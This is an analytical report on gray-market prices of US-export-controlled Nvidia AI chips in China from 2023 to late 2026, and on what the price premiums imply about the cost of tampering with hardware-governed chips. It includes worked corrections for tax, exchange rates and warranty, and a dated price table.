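# Gray-market prices of export-controlled AI chips and what they imply about the cost of tampering

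## Export controls, the gray market and the question the price gap is meant to answer

AI accelerators are chips built to train and run large AI models, and most buyers want those designed by the American company Nvidia. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China and some other countries. Buyers there still get them through a gray market, meaning trade in controlled chips outside the maker's authorised channels, and they usually pay more than the same hardware costs where it is legal to sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

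Engineers and legislators have proposed building limits into the chips so that smuggled ones could be detected or would stop working. Designers of these limits need to estimate how much someone would be willing to spend to disable them. The premium that buyers pay on the gray market is one of the few pieces of evidence for that estimate.

### What the United States controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued its first rules on AI chips in October 2022. The rules required a licence to sell chips above certain performance thresholds to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made slower versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, and in October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds to cover those as well. Nvidia could sell a further cut-down model, the H20, without a licence until April 2025, when the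 government told the company that it needed one. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. The US still allows H200 sales case by case, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, while Congress is close to barring sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

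A country is a restricted market for a chip if exporting the chip there requires a licence that the bureau rarely or never grants. The status depends on both the chip and the country, so China can be closed to one Nvidia model and partly open to another.

These export controls govern sales. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they depend on abilities they do not provide: checking who uses a chip after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and keeping restricted parties from renting equivalent capacity in the cloud. The Commerce Department introduced new rules on remote access in November 2026.

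### Why there is a gray market, and why its prices are visible

The controls cut the supply of chips to China but not the demand. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reported that a year after the first rules, Chinese technology companies had placed $5 billion of orders for the American chips they could still buy legally, and new orders faced a wait of more than half a year. The paper also gave a reason to expect the pressure to grow. The thresholds were fixed while chips outside China roughly doubled in performance per dollar every two years, so the gap between the chips Chinese companies could legally buy and those available to their foreign competitors would widen.

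CNAS guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or at most a few thousand, would enter China in 2023. Later cases are much larger. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 indictment of the owner of a Californian server business, which alleges that more than $300 million of servers were diverted. It also cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025.

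The export violates American law, but once a machine is inside China, Chinese law generally leaves its owner free to sell it, so dealers can quote prices fairly openly. If the resale were illegal in China too, there would be far fewer prices to collect. CNAS cited reports from Shenzhen of small quantities on sale and a video on Chinese social media of a person with four H100s.

Most of those prices are for servers, which is how data centres usually buy accelerators. A server here holds eight accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Dividing its price by eight gives a price per chip that includes a share of the cost of the other components, which matters little as long as the servers being compared have the same configuration.

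### Governed chips

In the smuggling cases that Rajaraman and colleagues list, investigators pieced the diversion together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. A governed chip is an accelerator meant to improve on this with a built-in mechanism that limits where, by whom or for what the chip can be used.

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal outruns light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and returns it, and the landmark times the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after a time t, the chip can be no farther away along the fibre than

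d = (speed of light in fibre × t) / 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds thus puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. But software and network traffic delay some legitimate replies more than others, and the verifier has to tolerate the slow ones. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each millisecond of tolerance adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty about the chip's location.

The other example is the time-limited licence, which is separate from the export licence a government grants to a seller. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes this licence as a small file that specifies one chip and the number of clock cycles it may run. A regulator signs the file cryptographically. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the file is meant for it and that it has not used this licence before. It then counts down as it works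 and halts at zero until a new licence arrives. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about six to twelve days of work at one to two billion cycles a second. A smuggled chip would therefore soon stop working unless its new owner could obtain licences under false pretences.

A chip without a valid licence is useless, whereas a chip that fails a location check may keep computing at full speed, and the only consequence may be that somebody learns it is missing. Rajaraman and colleagues propose combining the two mechanisms. A chip would get a short "execution lease" each time it passes a location check, and would halt when the lease runs out. They have simulated parts of this scheme but have not built it.

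The value of tampering, meaning any interference that makes a governed chip work without its limits, therefore depends on the limit. Tampering with a chip that needs a licence to run gives full use of the chip, while tampering with one that only reports its location hides where it is. The reseller who has to account for the chip may need that concealment more than the company in China that runs it.

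Sources disagree about how soon these mechanisms could be ready. Petrie thought that a firmware version (low-level software stored on the device) could reach existing chips within a year, since public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features. Ansari says that on-chip metering, which counts a chip's work, still needs research and development. The review cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and four more years to deploy them widely. The disagreement is partly about how much resistance to tampering to require. Petrie concedes that the firmware version would be open to physical attacks, but expects these to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

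### Where the mechanisms stand in late 2026

The main bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June, Michigan congressman Huizenga offered a version of it for the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI data-centre chips be secured by a mechanism that reliably shows whether they have been diverted.

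The acceptable mechanisms include location pings of the kind just described, periodic on-site audits, and attestations by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. Because the audits and attestations require no change to the chip, an exporter could comply with such a law without selling any governed chips. Nothing in the text directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a limit that stops a device from working outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs new hardware.

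One provision would require Commerce to assess ways of preventing tampering, including an estimate of what it would cost to defeat them at scale. The first assessment would be due within two years of enactment, followed by one each year for three years.

None of this was law by early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal counts three bills and says Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so enactment is likely, but the deadlines are distant. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) calculates that stricter mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. Rehman is a blogger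 who disclaims legal expertise but works from the committee's text.

Industry has taken some steps voluntarily. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing, to use the tool outside the United States, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, its weakness is that the chip's operator controls the reporting software and can remove it.

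The industry has given two answers on whether stronger tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays his account from MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

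Neither Fleet Intelligence nor the pending bill would make a chip stop working in Shenzhen. A stronger kind of governed chip would, but it is still a proposal, and there is no record of what buyers have paid to unlock one. Estimates of how hard such a chip should be to break therefore have to rely on other evidence.

### From a price gap to the cost of tampering

Two measures of the gap compare the restricted-market price with the reference price, which is what the same server costs at the same time where its sale is legal, normally in the United States. The premium is the restricted-market price minus the reference price, in dollars per chip. The price ratio is the restricted-market price divided by the reference price.

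Suppose an eight-chip server costs $400,000 in the United States and $600,000 in China, or $50,000 and $75,000 per chip. The premium is $25,000 per chip and the price ratio is 1.5. If both prices later fall by half, the ratio is still 1.5 but the premium is only $12,500. The ratio is useful for comparing different models or years. The premium matters more for tampering, because it can be compared directly with what an attacker spends on equipment and labour.

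The argument from prices is that tampering with a governed chip should cost more than the gray-market premium. A buyer in China who pays $75,000 for a $50,000 chip has shown that getting around the rule at the border is worth at least $25,000 to them. A governed chip enforces the rule in the device instead, so the same buyer should be ready to spend a similar sum on getting around it there. If someone can unlock the chip for $5,000, the buyer will pay and the mechanism will fail to deter them, whereas $100,000 per chip looks like a bad bargain.

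This argument is attractive because it provides a benchmark for judging whether a mechanism is good enough. Suppose Commerce did produce its estimate and found that defeating some mechanism at scale would cost $10,000 a chip. The mechanism would look too weak if the premium were $25,000, but adequate if it were $3,000.

Two gaps in the argument limit how far this comparison can be trusted. The first is that buyers pay roughly the same price however badly they want the goods, so the price matches only the valuation of the marginal buyer, the one who would drop out if it rose slightly. In the invented case, an AI laboratory might have been willing to pay $200,000 for each chip but paid $75,000 because that was what dealers were asking. Its $25,000 premium is a poor guide to what it would spend on tampering if tampering were the only way to get the computing power. A designer who treated the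 premium as a ceiling on attackers' budgets would underestimate the buyers with the most money and the strongest motives.

The other gap is that tampering differs from smuggling. The gray-market buyer gets a chip that works as the maker intended and that someone else has already brought in. With tampering, a large part of the expense may come before the first chip is unlocked, an attempt may ruin the chip, and the maker may respond with a change that protects the next batch. If the governed chip is itself barred from China, a buyer there has to pay for both smuggling and unlocking, and only what is left of the premium after the smuggler's share can go toward unlocking. If the government instead allows governed chips to be sold in China because of their built-in limits, a possibility that Petrie raises as an incentive for chipmakers, the buyer has no smuggler to pay and could spend the whole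 $25,000 on tampering.

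## Collecting price reports and making them comparable

Most gray-market prices become public as a single number in a news story. To calculate a premium from that number, an analyst has to judge its source, choose a US price to subtract, and correct for differences in what gray-market and US buyers get. Any of these steps can change the result by more than $10,000 per chip.

A story by three Reuters journalists, Pan, Mo and Chen, makes a good worked example. On 30 April 2026 they reported that a server with eight B300 chips, Nvidia's most advanced, cost about 7 million yuan in China, or $1 million in round figures. The same server cost about $550,000 in the United States. The raw premium is

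($1,000,000 − $550,000) / 8 = $56,250 per chip,

and the price ratio is 1.8. The premium is raw because nobody has yet checked that the two prices cover the same thing.

### Grading the source

An asking price is what a seller quotes, and a transaction price is what a buyer demonstrably paid. Most published figures are asking prices. It is reasonable to rank sources by how close their figures come to transaction prices, with court records and contracts first, followed by procurement documents, several independent traders, a single trader, and online listings.

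Court records are a good source for quantities and models, but prosecutors may have no reason to publish a price, since their task is to prove an offence. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged eight people over 74 B300 servers sold to China. *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) reported unlawful gains of more than NT$600 million, and *涉走私英伟达芯片至中国 台湾8人遭起诉* (大纪元, 2026) put them above NT$670 million. The larger figure is roughly $285,000 per server. That looks like a markup, but it could be the gain before or after the group's expenses, and later middlemen may have added their own markups. The gains are also only alleged in an indictment.

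A contract can give an analyst nearly all the details needed, but it proves only that two parties agreed on a price, and the sale may not have gone through. For its October 2026 investigation *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"), the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志) obtained a September contract that gives a price per server including tax, a delivery window and penalties for breach. Dealers also told the magazine about sellers who took orders at one price and backed out when the market rose.

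Chinese universities and state bodies publish records of many of their purchases, and C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, has searched these records for restricted chips. For a New York Times investigation in August 2024, it reviewed more than 100,000 of them and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers, but its announcement gives no prices. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, which covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11,942,350 yuan, or about $1.7 million.

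The average is about 213,000 yuan, or $30,000, per chip, but it is nearly useless as a price. The purchases mix different models, and one of the listed contracts is for four A100s, which are two generations older than the B300. Restricted chips are also often part of large orders that cover many products and vendors, so the value given for the chips depends on how someone divided up the total. A tender that has not been awarded, such as the one Shanghai Maritime University had issued for two A800s and ten gaming cards, can show only what the buyer hopes or expects to pay. Procurement documents are therefore strong evidence of who buys restricted chips, but good evidence of price only when an awarded contract lists the chip on its own line.

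Pan and colleagues relied on four industry sources, two of whom also gave the US price. If the four sources separately named about the same figure, it is probably close to the going rate, even if none of them disclosed a deal. If they were all repeating one dealer's offer, they count as only one source. Readers cannot tell whether this happened because the four are anonymous. In a later report, several people in the trade told 财经杂志 that a B300 server in stock in Shenzhen cost between 5.5 and 7 million yuan in April. The Reuters figure is at the top of that range. At 5.5 million yuan, the raw premium would be only about $30,000 per chip.

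Price reports should be counted by original source, not by article. The Standard in Hong Kong carried the same Reuters story. In June, *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, stated that prices had approached $1 million in April, citing only unnamed trade media. Neither article should enter a dataset as a second observation.

A single trader's word shows what one seller asked, or claims to have asked, and it is much stronger when backed by paperwork. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* reports that a trader showed New York Times reporters evidence of an April 2024 shipment of more than 2,000 Nvidia chips worth $103 million. This evidence ranks near the contracts, although only one person supplied it.

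Online listings are the easiest source to collect and the least reliable. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, searched three Chinese platforms: the forum Baidu Tieba and the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. They used software to find candidates and then checked by hand whether each listing claimed to offer a controlled chip. This left 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on Tieba also stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives

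57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips,

which is close to the 100,000 H100s that the authors say the data imply for December 2024.

Grunewald and Fist also call the data patchy and likely unreliable. Some listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods. Large sales are probably missing, because big buyers can get lower prices and more dependable delivery by negotiating with suppliers further up the chain. Double counting is another risk. One middleman told 财经杂志 that he had gone to a Shenzhen hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying. He found forty or fifty people waiting there, and everyone he asked was also a middleman. If each of them had advertised the servers, the same stock would have appeared dozens of times. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, and price analysts should probably use them only for that purpose.

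### Which way the errors run

Most of the errors push reported prices up. Asking prices overstate what buyers pay whenever there is room to bargain, and they are weak evidence of what anyone pays when dealers cannot deliver the goods. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relayed a quote of $3 million for a B300 server from the South China Morning Post in December 2026, but resellers in Shenzhen said in the same article that B300 servers had long been out of stock and that buyers had to settle for older chips.

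Small lots also cost more per chip. The Japan Times (2023) found two vendors in a Shenzhen electronics market who could provide small numbers of A100s at $20,000 each, double the usual price. Reporters can easily check such stalls, but companies don't equip data centres from them. According to The Decoder, traders told the New York Times that customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. The premium at a market stall may therefore be a poor guide to what those customers paid.

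Journalists understandably favor the most striking price quote. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) lists servers at "up to $3.4 million" in its headline. An "up to" figure is the highest the reporter found, so a dataset should record it as a maximum. The middle of the same set of quotes would be more useful.

Fraud can distort prices in either direction, so a surprisingly low offer deserves as much doubt as a high one. A swindler seeking a deposit has a reason to quote below the market, while invented buyers make demand look stronger than it is. 财经杂志 describes both kinds of deception, including a supposed buyer who sent forged bank records. It also describes a middleman who vanished with the payment for a memory order worth more than 8 million yuan.

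There is no established discount for converting asking prices into transaction prices, so recording a range is better than subtracting an invented percentage.

### Choosing the reference price

The US price of a B300 server is also uncertain, with figures from 2026 running from about $400,000 to $600,000. The low figure comes from 快科技, which calls it the public US price of a DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand version of the server. The high figure is implied by Ferreira, whose headline puts Chinese prices at five to six times US prices; one-sixth of $3.4 million is a little under $600,000. The traders who spoke to Pan and colleagues quoted $550,000, up from about $500,000 in late 2025. 财经杂志 also gives $550,000, which it describes as the factory price.

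With the Chinese price fixed at $1 million, the choice has this effect:

| US reference price | Raw premium per chip | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $75,000 | 2.5 |
| $500,000 | $62,500 | 2.0 |
| $550,000 | $56,250 | 1.8 |
| $600,000 | $50,000 | 1.7 |

The premium is 50% larger at the lowest reference price than at the highest, even though the price in China is the same. A careless choice of reference price can also exaggerate the markup. 快科技 compared a June quote of about $1.1 million with its reference price of $400,000 and concluded that buyers were paying a markup of nearly 200%. With a reference price of $550,000, the markup would have been 100%.

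A reference price should be for an order of similar size, as well as for the same machine and date. A cloud company that buys thousands of servers can negotiate a discount, so its price is the wrong comparison for a Chinese firm that buys thirty. The reference price should also be one at which a buyer could get the server, since a list price is a poor reference if there is a long queue.

By these tests, $550,000 is the best match for the April quote, because traders gave both prices at the same time for the same kind of server. But it comes from two anonymous people in the trade, not from an American seller's invoice. The $400,000 figure is hard to reconcile with a US price that had already reached $500,000 months earlier and was rising. It may describe an older or more basic machine. A published invoice would settle the question. Until then, it makes sense to calculate with $550,000 and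 show the other values as a range.

### Adjusting the quote

**Date.** The Chinese and US prices have to come from the same weeks. According to Pan and colleagues, the Chinese price rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million by the end of April. That is an average of at least 600,000 yuan a month, or at least $11,000 per chip. A quote that was a month old when the story appeared would misstate the premium by about that much. Pairing the April price in China with the US price of late 2025 would add another $6,000. News stories rarely give the date of the quote, so the publication date has to be used instead.

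**Exchange rate.** The Reuters story includes a rate of 6.8302 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, 7 million yuan is $1,025,000, not $1 million, and the premium is about $59,400 per chip instead of $56,250. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in "about 7 million", but keeping the original yuan figure and converting it at that day's rate easily avoids it.

**Tax.** China charges value-added tax (VAT), which sellers add to the price at each stage of the trade. US server prices normally leave out sales tax. If a Chinese quote includes VAT, part of the apparent premium is tax rather than an effect of export controls. 财经杂志 gives the rate as 13% for ordinary goods imported from Hong Kong.

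Whether gray-market quotes include the tax varies from deal to deal. The September contract did include it. In another deal that the magazine followed, for servers with chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, the seller would bear only ten of the 13 percentage points, and the two sides haggled over the rest. Pan and colleagues do not mention tax, so the April premium needs two versions. If the 7 million yuan includes VAT, the price without it is

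7,000,000 / 1.13 = 6,195,000 yuan, or about $907,000.

The premium then falls from $59,400 to about $44,600 per chip. The tax is less than 12% of the quoted price but a quarter of the premium, because the premium is only the part of the price above $550,000. Any error in the Chinese price is likewise a larger percentage of the premium than of the price.

The right premium also depends on the buyer's tax position. A Chinese company with a valid invoice can normally deduct the VAT it pays on equipment from the VAT it charges its customers. It recovers the tax, so the lower premium applies. For a buyer without an invoice, the tax is part of the chip's cost.

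A "B300 server" can be an Nvidia DGX or another manufacturer's machine, and the memory and networking equipment can vary. The September contract specifies "B300 (3T)", which apparently refers to three terabytes of main memory. The April story gives only the number of chips. We can't correct the prices for these differences without more detail, which is one reason to keep a wide range for the reference price.

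Wear matters little in this example, because Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 in September 2025 and no server on sale in April 2026 could have run for much longer than seven months. Wear matters more for older models. Industry sources in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, said that Nvidia chips generally last two to five years before they need repair, and that some A100s and H100s in China had been running around the clock for years. The right comparison for the price of one of those chips is the price of a used one in the United States.

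**Delivery time.** Servers in stock sell for more than servers promised for later delivery. According to 财经杂志, the price in the September contract was 10.3 million yuan for delivery in four to eight weeks, when servers in stock cost more than 15 million. The cost of waiting cannot explain this gap, because even at the highest rent in the April story, 190,000 yuan a month, two months without a server would cost 380,000 yuan.

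Most of the gap probably reflects the risk that the seller will not deliver. The magazine gives the example of a seller who agrees to supply a server for 7 million yuan, then sees the price of servers in stock pass 13 million before delivery. The seller can break the contract, pay a 30% penalty, sell to someone else and still come out three to four million yuan ahead. A series that mixes prices for advance orders and servers in stock will show jumps that never happened. Pan and colleagues give no delivery terms, so the April figure could be for either, although it agrees with the prices for servers in stock that 财经杂志 later collected.

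**Warranty and support.** Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years, according to BNN Bloomberg. It cannot legally do this for restricted products in China. One repair firm in Shenzhen charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, and another charged about 10% of the chip's original price. For a B300, that is about $6,900 if the original price is taken as one-eighth of the US server price. If each chip needs one repair in three years, the missing warranty is worth between $1,400 and $6,900 per chip.

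This correction raises the premium, because the American price of $550,000 includes a warranty and the higher Chinese price does not. The reference price for an equivalent server without a warranty should therefore be lower. The estimate is rough because the two firms mostly repair H100s, A100s and other older chips, and a B300 may cost more to fix. Some failures will also be beyond repair, and the estimate leaves out the time a server stands idle.

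Together these corrections put the April premium at $46,000 to $66,000 per chip, with a reference price of $550,000. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about tax, because the story doesn't say whether the reported price includes it. The range also assumes that the 7 million yuan price is correct. If the true price was 5.5 million yuan with tax included, the premium was only about $22,000 to $27,000.

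### Testing the price against the rent

A server earns money, so its rent offers a separate check on its price. Pan and colleagues reported that rents in China had gone as high as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. They do not specify that this is for a whole server, but a rent of 190,000 yuan per chip would repay the purchase in less than five months, which is hard to believe. For a server, the payback time is

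7,000,000 / 190,000 = 36.8 months,

or about 37 months before running costs. Since 190,000 yuan was the top of the market, an owner on an ordinary contract would have waited longer. Electricity, space in a data centre and repairs add to the wait.

That payback is slow for equipment that newer models soon outperform. The one-year contract brings in 2.28 million yuan, a third of the purchase price, and the owner has to recover the rest by renting the server out again or selling it. The payback time would be 29 months at a purchase price of 5.5 million yuan and 21 months at the late-2025 price.

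方 gives a US rent of $7.19 an hour for a B300 in late November 2026. If that is per chip, as is usual, eight chips rented out continuously would earn about $42,000 a month and repay a $550,000 server in 13 months. The April rent in China comes to only about $4.80 per chip per hour. The comparison is rough, because the two figures are seven months apart and a one-year contract normally costs less per hour than a short rental. Still, the April rent shows no sign of the scarcity that had nearly doubled the purchase price.

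One likely reason is that Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres abroad, which limited what owners in China could charge. The US Commerce Department closed that route on 16 November 2026. 方 reports that by early December B300 rents in China had risen by almost 10%, while US rents had fallen by 7% since October. An analyst who uses rents to check prices therefore needs to know which rules applied at the time.

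Some owners may have rented out servers for as little as 190,000 yuan a month, instead of selling them for 7 million, because they doubted that they could find a buyer at that price. Others may have expected to sell for more later, and by October asking prices in Shenzhen were above 17 million yuan. If they did, part of the April price reflected expected further increases rather than the value of the computing.

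The rent fits better with the lower part of the range that 财经杂志 gives for April. That is a reason to treat the Reuters figure of 7 million yuan as a high estimate for that month, though it does not prove the figure wrong.

### What to record

A usable record keeps what the source stated apart from what the analyst worked out, so that others can redo the calculation when a better reference price or the tax status comes to light. Blanks should stay blank. If someone fills in "tax included" as a guess, the next reader will take it for a fact. The April report would look like this:

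| Field | Entry for the April 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Date of quote | Not stated; published 30 April 2026 |
| Original source | Reuters; reprints not counted |
| Type of source | Four anonymous industry sources |
| Asking or transaction price | Not stated; treat as asking price |
| Model and configuration | Server with eight B300s; maker, memory and networking not stated |
| Condition | Not stated; at most about seven months old |
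| Quantity | Not stated |
| Price in original currency | About 7 million yuan |
| Exchange rate | 6.8302 yuan to the dollar |
| Tax | Not stated; 13% if included |
| Place and time of delivery | China; time not stated |
| Warranty and support | None from Nvidia |
| Reference price and its source | About $550,000, from two of the same sources; range $400,000 to $600,000 |
| Rent at the same date | Up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, presumably per server |
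| Other reports for the same month | 5.5 to 7 million yuan (财经杂志) |
| Raw premium | About $56,000 per chip |
| Adjusted premium | $46,000 to $66,000 per chip at a reference price of $550,000 |

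## Reported prices in China from 2023 to December 2026 and what moved them

In late 2025, a server with eight B300s cost about 13% more in China than in the United States, a gap that value-added tax alone could explain. A year later, sellers in Shenzhen were asking five to six times the US price. Between those dates, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of a large server maker with diverting Nvidia hardware, China kept legal chips out, demand for computing surged, and the US government cut Chinese companies off from chips in foreign data centres. These events overlap, and there are too few dated prices to separate their effects cleanly.

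Many of the prices come from three Financial Times investigations. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* recounts the first, a 2024 comparison of A100 rents in China and the United States. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) covered the B200, the B300's predecessor. In June 2026 the newspaper asked Chinese chip traders about the B300 and several cheaper chips. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* and OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* summarize the results. The prices for August to October 2026 come from 财经杂志, and those for the last weeks of the series come from *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Ferreira, 方 and Downing, 2026).

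| Date | Product | Price in China | Reference price | Premium per chip | Price ratio | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One A100 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2.0 | Two vendors, small lots (TechPowerUp) |
| 2024 | Rent of eight A100s | $6 an hour | $10 an hour | −$0.50 an hour | 0.6 | Data-centre rates (GZERO Media) |
| Mid-May 2025 | B200 server | Over 4m yuan | About $300,000 | Over $32,000 | Over 1.8 | Contracts and traders (Wu and Olcott) |
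| July 2025 | B200 server | 3m–3.5m yuan | About $300,000 | $15,000–24,000 | 1.4–1.6 | Contracts and traders (Wu and Olcott) |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | About 4m yuan | $500,000 | $8,000 | 1.1 | Industry sources (Pan and colleagues) |
| Late 2025 | A100 server | 200,000 yuan | None found | – | – | Traders (Tom's Hardware) |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 5.5m–7m yuan | $550,000 | $32,000–59,000 | 1.5–1.9 | Industry sources (Pan and colleagues; 财经杂志) |
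| June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8m yuan | $550,000 | Over $78,000 | Over 2.1 | Traders (OODA Loop) |
| June 2026 | A100 server | Up to 600,000 yuan | None found | – | – | Traders (Tom's Hardware) |
| Early August 2026 | B300 server, 8–12 weeks' wait | $1.35m | $550,000 | $100,000 | 2.5 | One trader (财经杂志) |
| 8 September 2026 | B300 server, 4–8 weeks' wait | 10.3m yuan with tax | $550,000 | $123,000 | 2.8 | Contract (财经杂志) |
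| September 2026 | B300 server in stock | Over 15m yuan | $550,000 | Over $211,000 | Over 4.0 | Traders (财经杂志) |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 server in stock | Over 17m yuan | $550,000 | Over $248,000 | Over 4.6 | Traders (财经杂志) |
| 9 November 2026 | B300 server | $2.8m | $550,000 | $281,000 | 5.1 | Press report (Downing) |
| Late November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4m | $550,000 | Up to $356,000 | Up to 6.2 | Sellers' quotes, hardware not authenticated (Ferreira) |
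| Early December 2026 | B300 server | $3m | $550,000 | $306,000 | 5.5 | Quote in a sold-out market (方) |

The dollar figures use each source's stated or implied exchange rate, from 7.16 yuan to the dollar in July 2025 to about 6.7 in autumn 2026. The assumed rate for late 2025 is 7.1. The premiums are not corrected for tax or missing warranties. The B200 reference price is derived from Wu and Olcott's statement that Chinese prices were about 50% above the average US price, so the July 2025 ratio only restates their finding. Using the Financial Times's US price for the B300, about $400,000 instead of $550,000, would add almost $19,000 per chip to every B300 premium from April 2026 on.

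Using the premium as the minimum cost of tampering would have given a figure of about $8,000 per chip in late 2025 and more than $300,000 for the same chip a year later. It therefore matters whether the rise had a lasting cause.

### Small premiums in 2023 and 2024

The 2023 A100 price is the Shenzhen stall price from a Reuters story that The Japan Times carried and TechPowerUp quoted. The vendors did not advertise the chips, and buyers had to ask discreetly, so the doubled price is poor evidence of a general shortage.

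Evidence from 2024 suggests that China had no general shortage of AI chips. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones. Computing time was cheaper in China, where data centres charged $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States.

Chinese data centres could hardly have offered these rents if they had paid the stall price. An A100 rented around the clock at 75 cents an hour would bring in about $6,600 a year, so an owner who had paid $20,000 would need three years to recover the purchase price, not counting electricity and repairs. An American owner who had paid $10,000 and charged $1.25 an hour would need eleven months.

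Tom's Hardware's June 2026 account of the Financial Times findings attributes the old discount to abundant smuggled supply. That is plausible, but Chinese companies could also buy A100s freely until October 2022, and those chips were still running. Differences in service or electricity costs could also explain part of the gap. The discount shows that A100-class computing power was not scarce in China in 2024, however the chips got there.

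### The B200 and the H20 ban of 2025

The first figures for Blackwell servers come from a January 2025 order, which the table omits because it is unclear what the money covered. According to Calcalist, a Shenzhen trader told the Wall Street Journal that a Shanghai customer had put about $3 million in escrow for a dozen servers. That comes to $250,000 per server, less than the US price of a B200 server implied by Financial Times reporting six months later. The money may have been a part payment, or the servers may have been a cheaper model.

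Wu and Olcott's prices are much better evidence, because they rest on dozens of sales contracts and company filings as well as interviews. Chinese distributors began selling B200 servers in quantity in May 2025, shortly after the US government stopped sales of the H20. The first servers cost more than 4 million yuan. By late July the price was between 3 and 3.5 million yuan, and the premium per chip had fallen from more than $32,000 to between $15,000 and $24,000.

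The return of the H20 was probably not the main reason for this fall. The price comparison goes back to mid-May, and for most of the time since then Chinese companies could not buy the H20. Jensen Huang announced in mid-July, only a week before the article, that sales would resume. Several distributors said that gray-market sales then dropped noticeably. "People are weighing their options now H20 is available again," one of them said.

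Growing supply explains the earlier part of the fall better. One distributor had received at least two shipments of a few hundred servers each since mid-May, and another said there was no shortage. The first B200s may also have sold at a high price because they were new. The distributors' testimony is therefore good evidence that the H20 affected how many B200s people bought in July, but weak evidence that it affected the price.

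Leading Chinese AI companies with operations abroad could not buy the servers without breaking compliance rules, so the main buyers setting the price were independent data centres that rented out the computing. Smaller companies in technology, finance and health care also bought some. The large AI companies could still affect gray-market prices indirectly, through the rent they were willing to pay for computing.

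### The B300's rise from late 2025 to June 2026

Some distributors advertised B300s in July 2025, before Nvidia had started mass production. By the end of the year, a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan, or roughly $563,000, compared with $500,000 in the US. If the Chinese price included 13% value-added tax, the pre-tax price was about $499,000 and there was no premium.

The apparent fall in the premium since the summer, when the B200 cost 50% more in China, depends on the reference price. With the $400,000 that the Financial Times uses, the premium for the B300 in late 2025 would be 40%, about the same as for the B200 in July.

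Prices clearly rose after that. Pan and colleagues reported about 7 million yuan at the end of April, and by June the Financial Times had found prices above 8 million. Traders and industry sources gave several explanations for the rise.

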